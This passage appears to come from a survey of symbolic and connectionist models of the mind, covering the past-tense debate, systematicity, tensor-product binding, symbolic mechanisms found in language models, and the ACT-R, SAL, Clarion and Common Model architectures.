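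Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the full network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, they added 410 more verbs, most of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. For about the first 20 of these rounds, wrong forms such as "gived" scored higher than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. The correct forms then scored higher again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

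The harder test used 86 verbs that were not in the network's training set. The network got more than 90% of the output features right, but it did less well on whole words. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only strong response. For another 12, the correct form appeared beside at least one wrong one. Only wrong forms appeared for six, and no response was strong enough to count for the last six. The network also produced "wept" and "clung", which were not in its training set, though "weeped" and "clinged" competed with them.

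Rumelhart and McClelland compared the result to a honeycomb. Its cells are regular because balls of wax press against one another, and the wax contains no rule about their shape. They argued that the past-tense rule likewise need not be "anything more than a description of the language". The network uses one procedure for regular, irregular, familiar and new verbs, and no part of it is a separate rule for adding *-ed*.

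### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. Connectionism is the approach that explains the mind with neural networks. Pinker and Prince went through the model part by part, and much of their case concerned the triples of sounds.

A set of triples does not record how often each triple occurs. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* and *algalgal* are different words made of exactly the same triples, so the network cannot tell them apart. The network could learn a rule that reverses every word, turning "pit" into "tip", about as easily as one that leaves words unchanged, although no human language forms a tense that way. Because its only input is sound, it must also give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, but the English forms are "rang" and "wrung".

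Pinker and Prince also objected to the order in which the network was given verbs. The first ten verbs were 80% irregular, while the full set of 420 was 80% regular. The network started to produce forms like "gived" just when that proportion changed, and they argued that children experience no such jump. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that their schedule exaggerated the change, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. That defence is weak, because a vocabulary can grow quickly without suddenly becoming more regular.

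The network also produced some strange past tenses. For "mail" it gave both "mailed" and "membled", for "tour" both "toured" and "toureder", and for "squat" it gave "squatted", "squat" and "squawked". For "type" and "snap" it gave only "typted" and "snapted". Rumelhart and McClelland thought that people would be unlikely to say "membled", but noted that most of the strange responses were weak and that extra connections between the output units might filter them out. They added that young children also make errors, and in a classic experiment had put the regular ending on invented verbs only 51% of the time. But a child who fails to add the ending to an invented verb such as "rick" does not usually say something like "membled" instead.

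These criticisms seriously undermined the model, but most of them concern its sound triples, its single layer and its training schedule. They do not rule out that another network could learn the past tense. In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)*, a letter to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince (1988) wrote that they had never claimed such networks were in principle unable to learn the rule. Many readers of *Perceptrons* had missed a similar distinction.

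The dispute then narrowed to how people form past tenses, and continued for decades. Pinker and his colleagues proposed that people form regular past tenses with a rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory, which is in effect a hybrid design for the mind. McClelland and Patterson explain in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that this proposal predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that the ending applies to any verb regardless of sound or meaning, and that brain damage can disrupt the rule separately from memory for irregular forms. A network account predicts the opposite in all three cases. Some evidence favours the rule. People readily add the regular ending to invented verbs as odd as "ploamph", whereas the 1986 network depended heavily on how closely a new verb resembled those it had learned. But later networks handled new verbs much better, and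 neither side won outright.

### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general attack in 1988, one that did not depend on the details of any particular network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that networks can have states that represent things. What they thought networks lacked was a "language of thought", in which representations combine into larger ones as words combine into sentences. Their main evidence was systematicity, the property that a mind able to think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". The argument runs roughly as follows:

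1. Human thought is systematic.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind's architecture has to explain it.
3. Symbolic architectures explain it, because both thoughts consist of the same symbols, and the same processes work on them in either arrangement.
4. A network whose representations have no parts does not explain it, because someone could build one with a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".
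5. A network whose representations do have parts, and which processes them according to their arrangement, is an implementation of a symbolic architecture.

The conclusion is that connectionism either fails to explain thought or succeeds only by describing the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs. In the second case, as McLaughlin (2009) puts it in *Systematicity redux*, connectionism offers no alternative to the language of thought.

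Some critics denied that human thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that people lose track of sentences with deeply nested clauses and let what they know about the world distort their judgements of logic. Many people accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. But someone who makes this mistake can still understand both "roses are flowers" and "flowers are roses". Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires only that people who can have one thought can also have the related one, which is hard to deny for simple cases like John and Mary.

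The claim that systematicity needs an explanation is also reasonable, but symbolic architectures explain less of it than the argument implies. A programmer could write Soar rules that accept John as the person who loves but never as the person who is loved. The water-jug chunk described earlier is a milder case, since it consists entirely of symbols but works only when both jugs hold exactly 3 litres. Symbols make systematic thought possible, but they guarantee it only if the rules are general enough. A defender can require general rules as part of the architecture, but then a connectionist may add requirements for networks too.

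Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about networks that use one unit for each whole thought. The open questions were whether a network could represent structure in some other way, and whether doing so would make it a symbol system.

### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, devised a way to represent structure in a network's activity. He described it in a 1987 conference paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, and developed it fully in 1990 in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Mary loves John", Mary fills the role of lover and John the role of loved.

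Every filler and every role has its own vector, which is just a list of numbers. Adding the fillers together is not enough. If Mary is (1, 2) and John is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Smolensky's method first binds each filler to its role with the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. It then adds the grids:

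*S = (filler 1 ⊗ role 1) + (filler 2 ⊗ role 2) + …*

Two-dimensional vectors allow only two independent roles, so this example keeps the verb fixed. The role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved is (1, −1).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Mary ⊗ lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| John ⊗ loved | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: "Mary loves John" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| For comparison: "John loves Mary" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

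The two sentences now have different representations. We can find out who does the loving in the first by multiplying each row by the lover vector and adding up. The first row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing both results by 2, which is the lover vector multiplied by itself in the same way, gives (1, 2), the vector for Mary.

This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. Multiplying them together gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so John's contribution disappears. Right angles are convenient, but exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. For example, if the role of loved were (1, 0), the sentence would have the rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). Multiplying by (0, 1), which cancels the role of loved and leaves the role of lover at full strength, again gives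 (1, 2). Only two roles can be linearly independent in two dimensions, so a full sentence, which needs a third role for the verb, requires longer vectors. The basic representation also grows with each level of nesting, as in "Ann knows that Mary loves John".

The tensor product gives vectors the structure that critics said they could not have. It is also systematic, since any model with vectors for Mary, John and the two roles can represent both sentences. But Smolensky specified the scheme himself, so it did not show that a network would learn anything similar from examples.

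Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts are not really there. When a symbolic system stores "Mary loves John", it stores a symbol for Mary that can have effects of its own. In the grid with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), no number belongs to Mary alone. That is true, but a network can perform the multiplication that recovers Mary, and the result can affect what it does next. The difficulty for Smolensky is that the more exactly a network recovers and uses the parts, the more it looks like an implementation of a symbol system. Researchers had by then offered several other networks in reply to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

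### From SCAN to meta-learning

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the philosophical argument into a measurable test in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They created a small artificial language called SCAN, in which about 20,000 commands translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to translate the commands.

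When the training set was a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. In another version, the training set used other verbs in every kind of combination but included "jump" only as a command by itself. A person who knows "walk twice" and learns "jump" can follow "jump twice" at once, but the best network translated only 1.2% of such commands correctly. When the test required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

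These results supported Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of such networks, because the networks did not become systematic even though their training data were perfectly systematic. According to Griffiths and colleagues, newer architectures alone did not solve the problem.

A different way of training solved part of the problem. In 2023 Lake and Baroni published *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Meta-learning means training on many small tasks so that a network gets better at learning new ones. Their network was a standard transformer, but the meanings of words such as "jump" changed from one task to the next, so memorising them was useless and the network had to infer them from the examples supplied with each task. It got at least 99.78% right on SCAN tests like the one with "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared a network trained this way with 25 people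 learning an invented language from 14 examples. The people got 81% of the answers right and the network 82%.

The network still got every one of SCAN's longer sequences wrong. It contained no symbolic part, but people had written the grammars that generated its training tasks, so they had designed systematicity into its training instead of its architecture.

### Inside language models

Language models get no such special lessons, but they routinely combine familiar parts in new ways. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. They also describe less systematic behaviour, such as capital letters or misspellings in a dangerous request making models more likely to answer it. Behaviour alone doesn't show how a model gets its right answers, so researchers began to look for the mechanism.

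In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used puzzles made of meaningless fragments of words. One puzzle gives "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest" as examples, followed by "ks ixe" and a blank. The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks"; if it were ABB, the answer would be "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B, a model from Meta, solved 95% of such puzzles after two examples. Because the fragments are random, knowing which ones usually go together doesn't help.

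The researchers concentrated on attention heads, of which this model has about 5,000. At each position in a text, a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector for every position up to that point. The better the match, the more of that position's "value" vector the head passes on. This moves information from one part of a text to another.

Yang and colleagues ran the model on pairs of puzzles to find the heads that mattered. In one pair, the first puzzle has the pattern ABA and ends with "ks ixe", while the second has the pattern ABB and ends with "ixe ks". The answer to both is "ks", which repeats the first item in the first puzzle and the second item in the second. They copied a head's output from the second run into the first. The answer should stay the same if the head carried only the fragment "ks", but the model should shift towards "ixe" if the head carried the abstract instruction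 to repeat the second item. They found the heads that carry a particular fragment with a second kind of pair, which kept the pattern the same and swapped the last two fragments.

The score for each head was the amount by which copying raised "ixe" relative to "ks". If "ixe" was 5 points behind before copying and 4 points behind after it, the head would score 1, even though the model still answered "ks". A high score therefore means that a head pushes the answer toward "ixe", not that it decides the answer alone.

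Three kinds of head stood out, in this order through the layers:

- **Symbol abstraction heads** compare the third item of each example with the two before it and mark it as an A or a B.
- **Symbolic induction heads** collect these marks at the end of the puzzle and predict which variable comes next, here A.
- **Retrieval heads** find the fragment that A stands for in the unfinished example and pass on "ks".

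When Yang and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all the heads were disabled. They also trained a simple decoder to identify the pattern, ABA or ABB, from the outputs of the first two kinds of head. The decoder was more than 98% accurate on fragments it had never seen, so the variables do not depend on particular fragments.

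They tested 13 models. All nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families solved the puzzles almost perfectly after ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

This is strong evidence that the models use variables, but not that they contain a tidy symbol system. The outputs of the heads that carry A and B also keep traces of the actual fragments. The same three stages appeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words, but the word analogies relied on partly different heads. In Soar, by contrast, the same mechanism matches variables in every subject.

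### Why the mechanisms appear

People designed the transformer and its training but did not write these heads into the models, so the question is whether the architecture or the training was responsible for them. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) showed that a specially designed transformer can run symbolic programs that people compile into it, but did not address whether one could learn them.

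In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB puzzles and varied the training data. To test for abstract variables, they calculated the average difference between the network's internal representations of A and B at the third item, and used it to turn one into the other without changing the input. They counted how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite pattern required.

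| Fragments in the training vocabulary | Patterns | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

With a vocabulary of 100 and two patterns, the networks solved new puzzles well, but mostly without the abstract variables. Much longer training eventually produced the variables in this setting too. In another experiment, each fragment always played the same role in training, so the network could rely on the fragment instead of the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary tests stayed near the maximum, but the share of flipped answers fell from 98% to almost zero.

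The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed suited to symbols, and the flips remained common. When they replaced the transformer with a plain multilayer network without attention, 100% of its answers flipped in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to train. They found symbol abstraction heads in their small transformers, but not the other two kinds of head. The small transformers applied the pattern by a different method, so the result explains only part of what happens in Llama.

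Researchers in this area have also returned to Smolensky's tensor products. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn something like them. They trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, then built a tensor-product formula to imitate each network's internal representation and fed the imitation to the half of the network that produces the answer. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the network still gave the right answer at least 97% of the time on average, for every task and type of network. A formula that ignored order failed. Roles based on a letter's neighbours, like the sound triples of 1986, did worse than positions, even though they gave the formula far more numbers to adjust.

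McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of structure in seven language models and could edit it. After they changed the role of "clever" in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked for sentences in which it was, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. But the method requires people to guess the roles in advance, and a formula can imitate the network well even if the network itself does not multiply fillers by roles.

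### What is left of the dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that systematic thought needs structured representations has held up well. Researchers have often found roles and fillers that vary independently inside networks that handle new combinations. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies succeeded without abstract variables only when the tests resembled the training. The networks failed when the tests reversed the fixed roles that their fragments had in training.

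Fodor and Pylyshyn were also right that a network's architecture does not guarantee systematicity. Whether the same transformer learned to use abstract variables depended on its training data. But they assumed that the guarantee had to come from the architecture. If varied experience can produce systematic thought in a network, it may do so in people too, and then the language of thought would not have to be built in.

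The word "merely" is the weakest part of the argument. Soar's C++ code is a good example of mere implementation, because one can predict which operator Soar will select without knowing how the code works. A description in terms of A and B predicts a language model's behavior much less well. One also has to know how varied the model's training was, which heads a subject uses and how much of the original wording those heads keep. Grant et al. (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that recurrent networks develop graded number variables and that shallow transformers learn very different solutions. A description of the symbols alone would leave out what distinguishes these systems.

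Researchers still disagree about which side this favours. Yang and colleagues see partial support for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the models seem to reason by developing symbol processing. Griffiths and colleagues, including Taylor Webb, who also worked with Yang, conclude that the success of networks weakens the case for symbols in the human mind. They argue that symbols describe the problems a mind has to solve, while networks come closer to describing how it solves them. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that language models combine the two traditions.

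Rumelhart and McClelland's main claim also still holds. A network can acquire rule-like behaviour from examples, even if nobody writes the rule and no sentence inside the network states it. The newer networks do not fit their suggestion that a rule can be just an outside observer's description. When Li and Webb changed A into B inside a network, it followed the opposite pattern, so the variable was part of the mechanism that produced the answer.

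## ACT-R and Clarion: joining rules and networks in models of the mind

The past-tense dispute often depended on small facts about behaviour, such as which errors children make and when. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, designed the cognitive architecture ACT-R to reproduce such facts, including how long people take to remember something and how often they fail. Production rules alone do this poorly, because a rule either matches or doesn't, so Anderson attached numbers to the symbols. Ron Sun, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, made a more radical change in his architecture, Clarion, by putting a neural network underneath its rules.

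### Facts and rules with numbers attached

*SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues, 2008) traces ACT-R to a 1973 theory of human memory. Anderson combined that theory with production rules in 1976. In 1983 he added activation, a number that determines how available each memory is.

ACT-R stores a fact as a chunk, a symbol with named slots. In Soar, the same word means a learned rule. The chunk for 3 + 4 = 7 has slots for the two numbers and their sum. Separate modules handle vision, movement, memory and goals, and each passes information to the rules through a small buffer. To add 3 and 4, one rule reads the goal and starts a search of memory for a matching fact. When the chunk arrives in the memory buffer, another rule copies 7 into the answer. Soar fires every rule that matches, but ACT-R fires only one rule at a time, as Anderson, Bothell and colleagues explain in *An Integrated Theory of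 the Mind*.

The availability of a chunk depends partly on its history. Its base-level activation is

*B = ln(Σ t^−d)*

where each *t* is the time since one use of the chunk, and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. For a fact used 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago, the three terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.333. They add up to 1.833, so *B* is about 0.61. Ten seconds later, if nothing has used the fact again, the times are 11, 14 and 19 seconds, the sum is 0.80 and *B* has fallen to −0.23. Frequent use and recent use both raise the number.

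Facts also gain activation from the current situation. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard calculation, in which a fixed amount of activation is divided equally among the cues a person is attending to. Each cue passes its share to the facts associated with it. The more facts a cue is associated with, the weaker each association is.

Suppose someone has learned that a hippie is in the park. The cues "hippie" and "park" share a total of 1, so each gets 0.5. The strength of an association is a maximum, here 2, minus the logarithm of the number of facts that share the cue. If each word appears in only one learned sentence, the fact gains 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If "park" appears in three sentences, its association drops to 2 − ln 3 = 0.90, and the fact gains only 1.45. Retrieval time in ACT-R is proportional to *e^−A*, where *A* is the total activation,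 so losing 0.55 makes recall take about 1.7 times as long. People show the same kind of slowdown, which psychologists call the fan effect. Random noise also changes the activation from moment to moment, and retrieval fails if the total is below a threshold.

Each rule has its own number, called its utility. After a rule contributes to a result, ACT-R moves the rule's utility part of the way towards the reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, an old utility of 2 and a reward of 5, the new utility is 2 + 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 2.6. When several rules match, noise makes the choice partly random. If the noise setting is 1, a rule with utility 2.6 beats a rule with utility 2 about 60% of the time. ACT-R relies on utility whenever rules compete, whereas Soar uses its learned numbers as a last resort.

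In ACT-R, people write the equations, the form of the chunks and most of the rules for a task. The program adjusts the activations and utilities as it runs, and it can merge rules that fire in succession into a new rule. Jilk and colleagues call this a hybrid of symbolic and "subsymbolic" levels, but it contains no neural network. A chunk contains the fact itself and its activation determines only how easily the system finds it, whereas a weight in a neural network helps to store knowledge.

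### ACT-R rebuilt as a neural network

Anderson had described activation in neural terms for years without showing that neurons could run the whole system. Lebiere and Anderson (1993), in *A Connectionist Implementation of the ACT-R Production System*, admitted that the neural claim was "more promissory than real" and tried to substantiate it. While others had started with networks and tried to get symbols out of them, Lebiere and Anderson started with a symbolic system that already matched a good deal of human data and asked how much of it networks could implement.

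Their version, ACT-RN, gives each type of fact its own network, partly to save connections. A fully connected network of 1,000 units has about a million connections, while ten networks of 100 units have about 100,000 between them. To recall the sum of 2 and 3, the system works as follows:

1. It copies the patterns for 2 and 3 into two slots of the addition memory.
2. Connections from those slots produce a rough pattern for the name of the fact.
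3. A further set of units, one for each stored fact, competes until one wins. The winner restores the exact pattern for the name.
4. Connections from the name fill in the remaining slots, including the 5.

The number of rounds the competition takes represents the time a person needs to remember. Rules compete in a similar way. Each rule has one unit, whose connections test the current goal, and the winning unit opens a path between the goal and one of the fact memories.

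The researchers still wrote the rules, in a notation close to ACT-R's own. They also chose a pattern for each number that reflected the number's size. The networks stored new facts by strengthening the connections between units that were active together. Lebiere and Anderson suggested that the same kind of learning could set the connections for rules.

Much of ACT-R did not fit into the network version, ACT-RN. In ACT-R, a slot could hold a list, and one rule could make elaborate comparisons across several facts. In ACT-RN, slots held only chunks, and each rule could consult only one memory and could not change stored facts directly. The original program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, had three large rules, while the network version needed 17 small ones. A program for adding columns of digits shrank from five rules to four, because storing 12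 as a separate 1 and 2 eliminated two rules and added one. Lebiere and Anderson thought the smaller steps were more realistic, and early results for the Tower of Hanoi closely followed the pattern of people's response times.

Jilk and colleagues say that ACT-RN was "not of practical use" but had a fundamental effect on later versions of ACT-R. ACT-R's designers removed many complex constructs that had been hard to build from networks. In 1994 they also added partial matching, which lets memory return a fact that only roughly fits a request. If a program requests the fact for 3 + 4, the fact for 3 + 5 is penalized for the mismatch, but memory can still return it. With an activation of 2 and a penalty of 0.8, it scores 1.2, so memory returns it over a correct fact with an activation of 1. The program then makes a humanlike slip, of a kind often thought possible only in neural networks.

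Lebiere and Anderson both co-wrote this history, so they are judging their own influence. But in 1993 they had predicted "a reduced and more constrained version" of the theory, and the later changes fit that prediction. ACT-R no longer included the networks, but its design incorporated the limits they had exposed. Partial matching applied only to the retrieval of facts, and in 2008 Jilk and colleagues still listed approximate matching of rules as an open problem.

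### SAL: a network for ACT-R's eyes

ACT-R's builders returned to real networks in 2006, when they began working with Randall O'Reilly and his colleagues at the University of Colorado, who had developed Leabra, a neural network model based on the biology of the brain. Leabra's units imitate the electrical behaviour of neurons in simplified form. It learns by correcting errors, by strengthening connections between units that are active together and, in some cases, by responding to reward.

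Leabra divides the brain into three large systems. One learns general patterns slowly, another stores new facts quickly, and the third keeps goals active and selects actions. The first two are separate because a single network cannot do both jobs well. General patterns need overlapping representations that change slowly, while a new name or fact needs a distinct representation immediately. ACT-R needs only one fact memory because it can create a new chunk immediately and build up the chunk's activation slowly. The two teams were startled to find that their models of the brain's overall organization were otherwise very similar.

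They called the combination SAL, for Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra. In their first demonstration, a simulated character searched rooms in the video game *Unreal Tournament*. An operator typed an instruction such as "find armor". ACT-R's rules guided the character from room to room and picked an object to look at. Leabra, the vision module, then classified the object from its raw image. If the category matched the target, the rules directed the character to pick it up.

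As in the robot architecture DIARC, hand-written control code calls a neural network for perception. People wrote the navigation rules and supplied the positions of objects and waypoints as symbols. They trained the network on the possible objects from many angles and distances and matched each visual category to its symbol by hand. Neither system could have done the task alone, since ACT-R could not recognise objects in raw images and no one had shown that Leabra could organise several minutes of searching. But Jilk and colleagues reported no success rate and described the integration as the simplest possible.

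A second model joined the systems more closely by giving ACT-R the changing activity inside Leabra's visual network, instead of only a finished label. It simulated the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of items often miss a target that closely follows another. The model reproduced the blink and two subtler effects: people who exert less control show less of a blink, and they sometimes report two adjacent targets in the wrong order. According to Jilk and colleagues, no earlier symbolic or neural model had captured those effects.

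Jilk and colleagues called SAL "explicitly pluralistic" because they regarded neither rules nor neurons as the more fundamental description of the mind. They drew a comparison with water. A theory of molecules explains why salt dissolves and a theory of waves explains the surf, but someone who knew only about single molecules would not expect waves. They argued that rules and neurons are likewise two incomplete descriptions of one mind, and that each can correct the other. This position avoids Fodor and Pylyshyn's choice between rejecting symbols and merely implementing them. It does not explain how a network comes to have symbols, and they acknowledged that neither ACT-R nor Leabra explained this either. Work on the combination continued until at least 2014, when Herd, Szabados and colleagues published *Integrating theories of motor sequencing in the SAL hybrid architecture*.

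### Clarion: rules drawn from a network

In ACT-R, knowing how to do something means having rules for it. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) objects that people usually use "procedural memory" to mean skills such as riding a bicycle. Most cyclists could not state the rules they follow. Clarion keeps such skills in neural networks at its lower level and rules at its upper level. Sun calls the first kind of knowledge implicit and the second explicit.

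Clarion can learn upwards, from the network to the rules, by a procedure called Rule-Extraction-Refinement. Suppose that a robot senses whether there is an obstacle ahead and whether the lights are on. Its network, which learns from reward, turns it left, and the move succeeds. Clarion turns that success into a rule:

*If there is an obstacle ahead and the lights are on, turn left.*

Clarion then counts how often the rule works and compares it with broader and narrower versions. For example, turning left might have worked 8 times out of 10 with an obstacle ahead and the lights on, and 17 times out of 20 with an obstacle ahead, whether or not the lights were on. To avoid trusting small samples too much, Clarion adds 1 to the successes and 2 to the attempts, which gives 9/12 = 0.75 for the original rule and 18/22 ≈ 0.82 for the broader one. The broader rule does better, so Clarion can drop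 the condition about the lights. If a rule starts to fail, Clarion narrows or deletes it.

Both levels recommend actions, and Clarion combines their recommendations. Knowledge can also move down from the rules to the network. An instructor can give the robot a rule, and the network then learns from the actions that the rule produces. People choose the inputs, the possible actions, the reward and the tests for keeping a rule, but they don't have to write the extracted rules. This only partly eases the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because the rules can refer only to features that the designers have already named, and so can't express other useful patterns that the network may have found.

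Sun proposes using a language model as a much larger lower level. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) argues that these models resemble human intuition because both come from extensive repeated experience and produce answers without checking every alternative. On this view, explicit rules should supply deliberate reasoning, and built-in motives should supply goals. Sun also says that cognitive architectures, some conceived in the 1970s, are badly out of date and need an overhaul.

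The comparison of language models with intuition is less convincing than it once was. It relied partly on early studies in which GPT-4 showed quick judgement but little reflection, and developers have since trained models to work through long problems in steps. Yang and colleagues also found that language models use abstract variables internally. A separate symbolic level may still help to check or explain an answer, but it is no longer obvious that deliberate reasoning needs one.

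Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, began to test the idea by trying to predict writers' personalities from their essays. The lower level uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For the upper level, a sliding window picks out runs of neighbouring words as possible conditions for rules. From "I love meeting new people", a three-word window would take "I love meeting", "love meeting new" and "meeting new people", and a rule might link the last of these to an outgoing personality.

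Killian and Sun say that the continuing experiments show potential for better predictions and clearer explanations, but they give no scores. Sentence-BERT is far smaller than the models behind chatbots, and it does not write text. Rules of this kind would be easy to read, but they may not explain a prediction, since the network may have relied on the meaning of the whole sentence rather than on the three words in the rule.

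### Language models joined to ACT-R

*Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) sketches several ways to connect language models to cognitive architectures. In one, the architecture supplies facts that the language model lacks. For example, a bus passenger asks for the next bus "downtown", meaning the office on weekdays and the gym at weekends. The architecture stores the passenger's earlier trips and the current day, so on a Saturday it prompts the model to search for buses to the gym. Another design, based on Clarion, would extract rules from a language model and use them to write that model's prompts.

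Romero and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write an ACT-R rule for choosing a bus route in snow and heavy traffic. The rule captured the intention but included two redundant settings. They doubted that a language model could keep a large collection of such rules consistent.

In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual relationship by using ACT-R to train a language model. In their task, a factory manager has to cut 4 seconds from either pre-assembly, which takes 40 seconds, or assembly, which takes 44, while adding as few defects as possible.

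Wu and colleagues first wrote an ACT-R program with 18 rules and three strategies, labelled novice, intermediate and expert. Rewards and penalties changed the utilities of the strategies, so the program tended to move from novice to expert over about 16 attempts. It made 2,012 decisions on 32 sets of problems. They then trained Llama-2 13B, a language model from Meta, to read a description of each problem and predict which section the ACT-R program had chosen.

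| Method | Agreement with ACT-R on unseen decisions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% |
| Llama-2 without the training | 36% |
| Llama-2 trained on ACT-R's decisions (LLM-ACTR) | 66% |

The improvement may be less impressive than it looks, because there were only two possible answers. If the untrained model always gave the same one, always giving the other would have scored 64%, almost as much as the trained model. A fairer baseline would have been to guess ACT-R's more frequent choice every time. The abstract refers to comparisons with models that reason in steps, but the only reported baselines are random guessing and the untrained model's probabilities.

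The language model also learned little from ACT-R. When Wu and colleagues tried to predict the strategy as well as the choice from the model's internal representations, accuracy was 42%. In a preliminary test, adding 240 full records of ACT-R's reasoning brought no significant improvement. The successful training used only the final decisions, so it transferred ACT-R's answers but not its way of reaching them, and the finished system runs no ACT-R rules.

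Another problem is that the scores measure agreement with a program, not with people or the best decision for the factory. Wu and colleagues concede that their ACT-R program needs more detailed human data. They also print the equation for updating utility with a plus sign where the standard version has a minus, and repeat the plus sign in their worked example. This may be only a misprint, but if the program used the plus sign, repeated penalties would lower a strategy's utility without limit.

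### The Common Model of Cognition

By 2017, builders of several architectures thought their designs had become similar enough to summarise in one outline. John Laird of Soar, Christian Lebiere of ACT-R and Paul Rosenbloom of Sigma published it as a "standard model of the mind", later called the Common Model of Cognition. The model has a working memory, a long-term memory for facts, a long-term memory for skills, and modules for perception and movement. In each cycle, the skill memory selects one action based on the contents of working memory, and complex behaviour consists of many such cycles.

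For these researchers, the model also settles the old question of whether symbols should come with numbers. Its memories contain symbols and the relations between them, along with quantities such as how recently the system used an item or how useful an action has been. The system learns automatically and gradually, acquiring new facts and rules and making adjustments based on reward. The model does not specify the mechanisms, but ACT-R's activation equation and Soar's chunking are each one way to implement part of it.

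*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study that tested the Common Model against brain scans, which Andrea Stocco published in 2021 with the model's three creators and others. The researchers assigned each of the model's components to a brain region, so that the connections between components became predictions about which regions influence which. They did the same for several rival designs. Then they used scans of people performing various tasks to estimate the influences between regions, and compared how well each design explained the data. They concluded that the Common Model "vastly outperforms all other architectures".

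The result favours the model's layout over the particular rivals tested. It is not evidence that the regions contain symbols or rules, because a set of neural networks connected in the same way would make the same predictions. Leabra is nearly such a system, and Jilk and colleagues had already noticed how closely its layout matches ACT-R's.

Later proposals have filled some of the gaps. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, propose adding one module for emotion and another for assessing the system's own state. Clarion has a separate module for reasoning about its own thinking, but Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, argue that the ordinary cycle can do this if working memory also receives the state of each module, memories of past episodes,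 and imagined situations marked as imaginary.

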